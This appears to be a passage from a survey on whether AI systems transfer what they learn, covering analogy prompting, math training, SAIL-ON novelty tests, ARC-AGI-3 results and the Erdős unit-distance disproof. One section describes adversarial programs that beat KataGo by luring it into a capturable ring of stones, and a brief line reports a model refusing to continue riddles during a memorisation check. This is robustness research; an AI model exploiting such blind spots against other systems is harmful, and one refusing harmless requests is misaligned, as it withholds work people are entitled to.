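More recent models can find distant analogies when told to look for them. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) gave 50 research problems to three models from 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). When the prompt asked only for a solution, between 1.6% and 8.8% of the answers were novel, depending on the model. When it asked for solutions from other fields, the range was 21.6% to 37.9%. When it required the model to first spell out which objects and relations corresponded, the range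 was 50.4% to 68.8%. One analogy compared electrical sources in the brain with earthquakes, since both send out waves that sensors pick up from outside. This led the model to a method that seismologists use to locate earthquakes.

A language model judged the novelty by consulting the literature. In a separate comparison, people rated the analogy-based solution as more novel than one from a plain request to draw on other fields 78% of the time, and they judged 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable. To test whether the ideas worked, Shen and colleagues also tried solutions on four biomedical problems. One solution gave the best results so far on two datasets about the properties of short strands of DNA or RNA.

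These results resemble the tumour experiments, where most students used the fortress story only after a hint. The models could draw the analogy but seldom did so unless asked. The resemblance isn't exact, because a model that answers a plain request with the standard solution may be giving the best advice.

Hints can also come from another model. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to suggest ideas to the larger Qwen2.5-32B, both from 2024. They tested the pair on 1,000 hard mathematics problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The larger model solved 19.0% of the problems in another 128 attempts without hints, and 39.2% in 128 attempts with hints. The hints also helped Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model from a different family, without further training. So a model can often carry out an approach that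 it would be unlikely to choose.

Labiad and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment with hints and found that the hints' benefit largely vanished once they let the unaided model give more varied answers. Tests of hints need a strong comparison group, whether the hints are for models or students. Labiad and colleagues' own tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether a hint generator trained on mathematics would help with other subjects.

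### The same procedure in prose, graphs and code

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a planning task to test whether a model can learn a procedure in one form and use it in another. In such a task, a salad might need eggs boiled for 10 minutes and vegetables chopped for 5, then 2 minutes of mixing. With enough cooks, the boiling and chopping happen at the same time, so the salad takes 12 minutes, not 17. The general method is to find the chain of steps that must follow one another and takes the most time.

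Lin and colleagues wrote the same problems in prose, as graphs that list which step leads to which, and as Python code. They trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models on one form and tested them on all three. The models were all from 2024 and had at most eight billion parameters. They improved on the form they were trained on, but their scores usually fell sharply on the others. A small Qwen model trained on graphs didn't use the same structure when the problem was in prose. Instead, it added up all the times, which gives 17 minutes for the salad.

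Practice on graphs still helped if some practice on prose followed it. The next table gives results for the smallest Qwen model, tested on prose.

| Training | Correct on prose problems |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on prose | 78.2% |
| 80 steps on prose | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on prose, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |
| 40 steps on graphs and prose mixed | 38.2% |
| 40 steps on code, then 40 on prose | 38.2% |

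The best of these results matches that of GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024 that had no special training. Whether this counts as transfer depends on the definition. The model trained only on graphs couldn't apply the method to prose, so it failed the classic test. But it then learned to solve prose problems better than a model that had practised on prose all along, which is transfer under the broader definition. Training on code first didn't help in this way, probably because the model hadn't learned the procedure well from code.

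Lin and colleagues conclude that models need extended training where people need only minimal exposure. But they tested no people, and the students in the tumour experiments often needed a hint. They also left out larger models because those already did reasonably well without training, so their results are weak evidence about the models that most people use.

### Reusing heuristics for delivery routes

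A language model can also write heuristics. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Programs for solving it often use a scoring rule that suggests which city to visit next, and a language model can write such a rule, test it and revise it. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to search for heuristics. One keeps and improves code, while the other keeps and improves written principles and turns them into code only to test them.

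They then put the finished code or principles from one problem into the prompts for another. One new problem involved delivery vehicles with limited capacity, another involved vehicles that need not return to the depot (open routes), and a third involved routes with a length limit. In the fourth, the cities stayed the same but the heuristic had to work in a different kind of solving program. The figures below, for problems with 500 stops, show the percentage by which each result fell short of the best method. In each cell, the first figure is for a search that started from scratch and the second is for one that reused the earlier heuristic.

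| What was reused, and type of search | Same problem, new solver | Limited capacity | Open routes | Limited length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, population search | 11.3 → 11.0 | 8.8 → 11.8 | 12.1 → 25.5 | 8.4 → 9.1 |
| Code, tree search | 6.7 → 7.8 | 8.8 → 13.1 | 9.0 → 10.9 | 9.2 → 8.0 |
| Principles, population search | 5.9 → 12.5 | 5.6 → 7.5 | 6.7 → 8.5 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Principles, tree search | 4.9 → 6.8 | 6.2 → 7.2 | 6.9 → 3.6 | 9.1 → 7.2 |

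Reuse helped in only 5 of the 16 comparisons. It roughly halved the shortfall on open routes in one case and more than doubled it in another. This may be because a rule for round trips gives weight to getting home, which doesn't matter on an open route. Written principles can include the condition under which a rule works, which code often leaves out. Lenat considered this condition, the if-part, essential.

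Nguyen and colleagues found that principles usually adapted better than code, as they did in seven of the eight pairs here. But the search that used principles was already ahead in all eight when it started from scratch, so much of its advantage may come from being a better way to design heuristics, whether or not they carry over. The study's basic comparison of the two methods used two small models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-5-nano (2025). A larger model might be better at recognizing which parts of an old heuristic still apply.

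### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. If the models learn general ways of reasoning from this training, they should also improve at other subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems in two ways, either having it imitate a larger model's worked solutions or rewarding it for each correct final answer. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with rewards but fell to 21.9% with imitation. On a test of following precise instructions, its score barely changed with rewards, from 69.2% to 70.0%, but fell to 42.3% with imitation.

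Over a year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same Qwen model and added Gemma 3 12B, also from 2025. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
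| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Getting better at mathematics therefore did not guarantee improvement elsewhere, even with the same training problems. On most tests, training by imitation again hurt performance more than training with rewards, though it raised Qwen's science score to 56.1%, higher than rewards did.

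Some of the gains are smaller than they look. Huan and colleagues reported that Qwen's planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, but Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same model before training. The two teams must have run or marked the test differently. Measured from the higher starting score, the gain is about 11 points instead of 55.

To explain the mixture of gains and losses, Cheng and colleagues describe a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In an idealized version of training, strategies that work on the training problems survive and the others disappear. The survivors keep their relative probabilities:

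new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all survivors.

Suppose that a model would try algebra on a new problem 50% of the time, a search through all cases 30% and a guess from the pattern 20%, and that training eliminates guessing and increases the other two by the same factor. Algebra then rises to 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% and search to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. Without learning a new strategy, the model has become more likely to solve problems that require search and unable to solve those that require guessing.

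The evidence fits this account only partly. A model answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the model's 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

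Allowing a model many more attempts at each problem gives a better idea of what it can solve at all. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 27 before training and 25 afterwards. On BoxNet, a task where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training can therefore narrow or widen the range of problems a model can solve.

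Other studies differ on whether mathematics training improves programming. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that it raised the score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, by 24.4 points. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports a study in which it improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced performance on programming by 3.23%. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, programming and science benefit most from training in other subjects, because the model already knows a lot about them and training brings that knowledge out. The model improved little on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless it trained on them directly.

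Near transfer is more dependable. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on several tasks of one type and tested it on another task of the same type. The score rose by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Qwen3-4B, from 2025, learned to produce mathematical counterexamples. Training with rewards raised its score on school-level word problems from 83% to 88%, while training by imitation alone left it at 82%.

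By this measure, models don't seem worse than people, who gain little in other subjects from lessons in chess or music. The comparison is loose because the models, unlike a child learning chess, have already been trained on much of the internet. It also covers only fairly small models with public parameters, since outside researchers generally can't retrain the largest commercial models this way.

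### Ruling out memory

Interpreting these experiments requires knowing what a model had already learned, and every method of checking this is incomplete. A text-completion check, like the one used for the riddles, gives a model the beginning of a published problem and compares its continuation with the original. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model has memorized the text, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it hasn't learned the problem. Qwen3.5 paraphrased many of the riddles closely but reproduced only one almost word for word, and a model could retain a riddle's solution, such as that Sunday is a horse, without retaining the wording. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact retrieval that usually works only if the wording barely changes, which excludes solutions retained in this way.

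The result also depends on how much text the model sees. After a pilot test, Fascendini and colleagues chose to show the first 40% of each riddle. With 20%, it was often unclear which riddle was meant, and with 60%, the rest was mostly a stock question that any model could supply. GPT-5.4 at first refused to continue four of the riddles, which could have been mistaken for not knowing them.

A model that solves a new problem can't have stored its answer, but it may have stored the method. An examination question written last week may need only a familiar technique with different numbers, so solving it is near transfer at most. The altered riddles and their answers are also now public, so a later model that gets them right may have seen them in training. An altered problem may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, as with the shuffled alphabets. Comparing how people do on the original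 and altered problems helps check for this, and people found the altered riddles easier than the originals.

Researchers who train a model can usually choose the data only for the last stage of training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* kept its test problems out of its own training data, but Qwen3-4B's earlier training may have included them. In such a study, a higher programming score after training on mathematics shows that the training helped, but not that a method carried over from mathematics to programming. The training may only have made the model better at using what it had already learned about programming.

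A model's score may also rise only because it has learned to format its answers correctly. *Where and What to Reward?* checked for this by sorting the errors on a mathematics test. Answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training. Even before training, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so better formatting explains little of the gain. The check doesn't separate better reasoning from better recall. To do that, researchers would need to control all of a model's training data, which so far they have done mainly with small models such as OthelloGPT.

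## Experiments that change the rules for an agent at work

Experimenters rarely know everything a machine has learned, but they can change the task while the machine is working, so that some of what it learned becomes wrong and it has to adapt. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme of such experiments called SAIL-ON from 2019 to 2023. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, AI systems could beat the best players at chess and Go, where the rules are rigid, but weren't very good at adapting to conditions troops face, such as an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

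### A change that nobody announces

People who test their own systems know what the test will contain. SAIL-ON therefore had different teams do the building and the testing, as Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI*. Ten teams built agents, and six others devised the changes, or novelties, and kept them secret from the builders. Each agent also had to work in several domains, including Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, so its builders couldn't tailor it to one game.

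In each trial, an agent and a baseline program that couldn't adapt played the same long series of games. Both had trained on the ordinary version. At some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling either program. They repeated the trial many times, introducing the novelty at different points. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who built the Monopoly tests, explain in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* that agents had to start reacting immediately and couldn't go offline to retrain.

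Holder and colleagues list eight types of novelty, with examples from chess.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player one of their own |
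| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

Some of these matter much more than others. A slow opponent hardly affects which move is best, but a player who doesn't know that captured pieces come back could lose a winning position.

The same change can also be trivial or decisive depending on the rules around it. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue. In one of Kejriwal and Thomas's examples, Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour no other property has. Its owner can now build there without owning Park Place, so a player who understands what the colours are for will want to buy it. If both turn lime green, nothing important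 has changed.

### Scoring the reaction

SAIL-ON used two main measures of how well an agent coped. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent with the baseline before the change:

NRP = agent's performance after ÷ baseline's performance before.

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two programs after the change:

PTI = agent's performance after ÷ (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after).

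In an invented example, the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 40% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. NRP is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, so the agent wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. PTI is 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.6. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than a program that couldn't adapt.

PTI can make an agent look better than it is. If the change had reduced the baseline to 5% and the agent to 15%, PTI would rise to 0.75, although the agent would be losing most of its games. NRP would be only 0.19.

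Both overall figures can also be the same for an agent that adapted and one that did not. One agent might win 30% of its games just after the change, then recover enough to average 60%. Another might win 60% throughout because the change never affected it. The evaluators could tell them apart because they also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the games after the change, which would be 0.375 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second.

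### Coping without noticing

Holder and colleagues report finding agents of the second kind, which coped because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed. They also report that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Looking for changes also takes resources that an agent could use for the task.

In the programme's last phase, agents also had to say what kind of novelty they had met, using a common list of categories. This didn't help them much in adapting, which makes sense because a category doesn't identify the specific change. For example, a chess player who knows that the novelty belongs under "events" still doesn't know that captured pieces will return.

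Kejriwal, Thomas and Li studied agents that never adapt. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), they tested 30 fixed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under 20 sets of payoffs. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the original payoffs, each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

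Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed nothing, but the more cooperative strategies did better when a lone cooperator earned more than a lone defector. Across the 20 versions, the average scores of the players that always cooperated or always defected ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, where 0.5 is an even result. The score of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, hardly varied. This is probably because it defects about as often as its opponent, so the two finish nearly level whatever the payoffs are. Tit-for-tat can do this without understanding the new game, but it also doesn't take advantage of the changed payoffs.

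The same study tested ten simple poker players under five rule changes, such as swapping the players' hands before the showdown. The player that chose its actions at random had the best average score. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change can't easily disrupt a strategy with no pattern. However, the random player was already beating one of the two most elaborate players before any rule changed, and that elaborate player ended up with only 24% of the money. The random player sometimes bets everything, and several of the others fold when an opponent does that. Its high score may therefore be due more to how its opponents play than to an ability to handle novelty.

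Hydra, one of the SAIL-ON agents, does adapt. In Angry Birds, where the player catapults birds at structures, it receives a list of objects and their locations and adds background knowledge, such as the mass of each bird. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) describes how it then plans a shot, observes the result and plans again. Replanning lets it recover from a bad shot but doesn't correct a wrong model of the physics. Hydra therefore also predicts the results of its actions and compares them with what happens, as Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. When they differ, it searches for a change to its model that would make the predictions match. For example, if its shots kept falling short, it might try a higher value for gravity.

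Mohan and colleagues found evidence that parts of this process worked in Angry Birds, a pole-balancing task and a Minecraft task. They call the process metareasoning because Hydra monitors its own behaviour and repairs its own model. But Hydra can only find repairs among the model changes it searches, so its designers still have to foresee roughly what sort of thing might change, though no longer each new situation.

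SAIL-ON also had a military test domain. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes simulated missions in which planning programs coordinate weapons and other means of affecting targets. The evaluators ran these missions as campaigns of successive battles, with some ordinary variation to imitate real-world messiness. By the end of the programme, every agent had to face all eight types of novelty in this domain and three others. Holder and colleagues draw general lessons from the programme but don't give scores for the military domain, so the military domain is better evidence of how to test a military planner than of how well one adapts.

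Holder and colleagues describe a study from that time in which people adapted better than AI agents to altered physics in Angry Birds. None of this work tested the language models that many agents now use.

### When the computer has changed

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues brought the same kind of test to language models in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026). Their agents did jobs on a computer by typing commands. The experimenters took a successful run and changed an unstated condition it depended on. For example, they might make the folder where the agent saved its results read-only. The instructions stayed the same, so they didn't mention the change. The experimenters kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a revised one worked.

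The table shows how often seven models succeeded on a single attempt at 140 pairs of tasks. The last column divides the second score by the first, which is like NRP with each model as its own baseline.

| Model | Original task | Changed task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% |
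| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% |

Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but much worse on the changed ones. Allowing GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning raised its score on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount.

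When the instructions disclosed the change but not how to handle it, the models recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Failing to notice the change was only part of the problem. According to a language model that labelled the runs, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each noticed a difference in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 then worked out what was wrong in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%, respectively. The weaker models tended to try the failed method again.

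Singh and colleagues found that a correct diagnosis goes with better adaptation, while SAIL-ON found little benefit in characterizing novelty. The results are compatible, because an agent can learn much more about what to do from "the folder is read-only" than from the name of a category.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether training could help. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8,000 unmodified tasks, which raised its score on original tasks from 36.3% to 56.9% but its score on changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When they used changed tasks for half of the training, the model scored 27.6% on changed tasks and almost as well as before on original ones. A version that also had to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising scored 37.9% on changed tasks.

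The test tasks and their changes were new to the model, so it had learned something that carried over. It is less clear how far that learning would carry. On a harder set of tasks, training with changes raised the score on changed tasks only from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%. The same program generated the changes for training and testing, and each test contained only one change. No people took the tests, so it is unknown how often a competent programmer would have got stuck.

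### Games without instructions

Another way to deprive an agent of prepared answers is to give it a task with rules it has never seen, as Chollet's ARC puzzles do. They follow his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In the version that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By December 2026 the best had reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

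Earlier gains on these puzzles may be partly due to coverage. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as plain numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or give a colour code. The foundation believes that leading models were trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A computer can generate such puzzles and check the answers, so a developer could train a model on millions of them. The test puzzle would still be new, but it might closely resemble several in the training data.

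The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells, and nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To make sure the games differed, the foundation compared the programs needed to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as separate programs for each, the games were probably too similar.

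Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²,

with a cap for machines that beat the human figure, which is roughly the median for people who completed that level. If people need 10 actions and a machine needs 20, it gets 25%. A machine that needs 50 gets 4%, and after that the foundation stops the run. Thinking between actions costs nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

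At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as slowly as the rules allow, would score 4% ÷ 15 = 0.27%. The models hardly got past the opening levels, which random play sometimes solves, so slow play alone doesn't explain their scores. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%.

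Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that each person could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

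Scores rose quickly but depend heavily on the test setup. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. All the scores below are from 2026.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
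| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026).

OpenAI had shown in July how much memory affected scores. With an earlier standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. It lost its reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again, and as the history grew, it also lost access to its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the same model's score to 38.3%. The standard setup is better for comparing models with one another, but the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing them with people, who remember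 what they were thinking a minute ago.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. As it played, it made up a shorthand to describe objects, positions and rules. In another test, where it could run its own code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols.

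### How much was preparation?

A rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could mean that models became better at learning new games, or that developers prepared them for this kind of game. The second explanation is plausible because preparation can be very effective. Researchers at Duke University designed software to help a model play ARC-AGI-3, using only three of the public games as they developed it. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another the score stayed at 0%.

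A system can be prepared for a benchmark's format without being trained on its games, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that uses an open-source model without internet access and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder built the system for ARC-AGI-3, and one version used a model with extra training on the system's own runs, but he didn't train any model on the test games, so the system still had to discover their rules while playing.

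An agent can solve one game by trying each key, noting what changes and testing a guess before relying on it, and the same method can solve another. Using it in a game with unfamiliar rules is transfer, and the high scores on private games are strong evidence that machines can do it. The games vary, but they all share the same screen, controls and sequence of levels, so the transfer is nearer than it might appear. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, but it can't see everything that went into a commercial model's training.

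In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but wrote that the key question was how robust its models of the games were. He expected it to have many problems in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

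Unlike in SAIL-ON, it is also clear from the start of an ARC-AGI-3 game that the player doesn't know the rules. The player has no habit to abandon, whereas the agent with the read-only folder had a method that used to work. A model could learn new games very well and still be slow to detect that a familiar one has changed.

### Repairing a Go program

If an agent fails in some situation, its developers can add examples of that situation to its training. Go is a good test of this remedy because programs can generate as many games as training requires, and the rules never change, so only the opponent's behaviour is new.

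*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. More computation didn't fully protect KataGo, which could still lose when it used ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

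KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two of the newer attackers to KataGo's training. After the researchers trained an older attacker further, it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which was using 65,536 search steps per move. The ring was bigger and more oblong than in the earlier attacks.

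The attackers' win rate fell from over 97% to 56%, which suggests that the extra training helped, although the two tests used different attackers and settings. But the attackers still won more than half their games against a program that no person can beat in normal play. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo evidently didn't learn a rule that covered all rings from examples of some.

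Weighted coverage explains why such a small gap can matter so much. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous rings arise in one ordinary game in a million, and that retraining deals with half of them. Coverage barely changes, because it was already 99.9999%. But those probabilities are for games against ordinary opponents. An attacker who finds one of the remaining rings can aim for it in every game, which may raise the probability of the uncovered situation from one in two million to more than half.

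This is also a reason to be cautious about the agents that Singh and colleagues trained on changed tasks. The agents improved on changes they had never seen, but nobody was searching for changes that would still make them fail.

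## What AI has done on open problems and long tasks

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of transfer because no training text contains the answer. A model may have learned every method it needs, but it still has to find the right ones and apply them to a new problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model did this with a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

### Points one unit apart

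Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Shrinking the grid's spacing gives more pairs of points one unit apart, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point a steps across and b steps up is √(a² + b²) steps away. If the spacing is 1/5, points five steps apart are one unit apart. Each point far enough from the edge then has 12 neighbours at that distance, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. But these neighbours are more steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid.

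| Spacing | Neighbours, away from the edge | Pairs in a 16 × 16 grid | Pairs in a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 | 19,800 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 | 56,248 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 | 72,144 |
| 1/√325 | 24 | 24 | 94,280 |

With the best spacing for each n, the number of pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The best proved upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is much higher.

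The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number (OpenAI, 2026). Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, a set with a million times as many points has only about 21% more pairs per point, but the conjecture ruled out every fixed positive δ.

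### Richer number systems

The grid is also a number system. Mathematicians write the point a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and call these numbers the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors there:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a neighbour at squared distance 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits into two different factors doubles the number of neighbours, but only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 split this way. The next ones are 17, 29 and 37. Each doubling therefore needs a larger prime than the last, which is why the advantage of Erdős's grid fades.

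The Gaussian integers are the simplest of many similar number systems. Others contain roots of other equations, such as √5. The degree of a system is the number of independent parts in each of its numbers. A Gaussian integer has two parts, and adding √5 makes four. In a system of higher degree, one ordinary prime can split into many more factors. The model kept the same ordinary primes and moved to systems of higher and higher degree, which gave it more choices without larger primes.

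In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simpler version of the disproof that needs only one prime, such as 101. Each number in one of their systems has f coordinates, each a point in a plane (f = 1 for the Gaussian integers). They take all the numbers whose coordinates lie within a fixed distance of a centre and keep only one coordinate of each, which projects a high-dimensional grid onto a plane. A number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so a unit step never moves a point far outside this region.

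Some invented figures show why this gives a fixed δ. Suppose raising f by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours each point has by 1.1. Then n = 1,000^f, and each point has about 1.1^f neighbours. Because 1.1 is about 1,000^0.0138, each point has about n^0.0138 neighbours, however large f becomes. The actual exponent in the simplified proof is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

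Numbers usually become more thinly spread as the degree rises, which can cancel the gain. The construction needs an infinite sequence of number systems where the spread stays limited and the chosen prime keeps splitting completely. Work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s shows that such sequences exist. Mathematicians had already used them to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions, but not to place points in a plane.

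### Where the ideas came from

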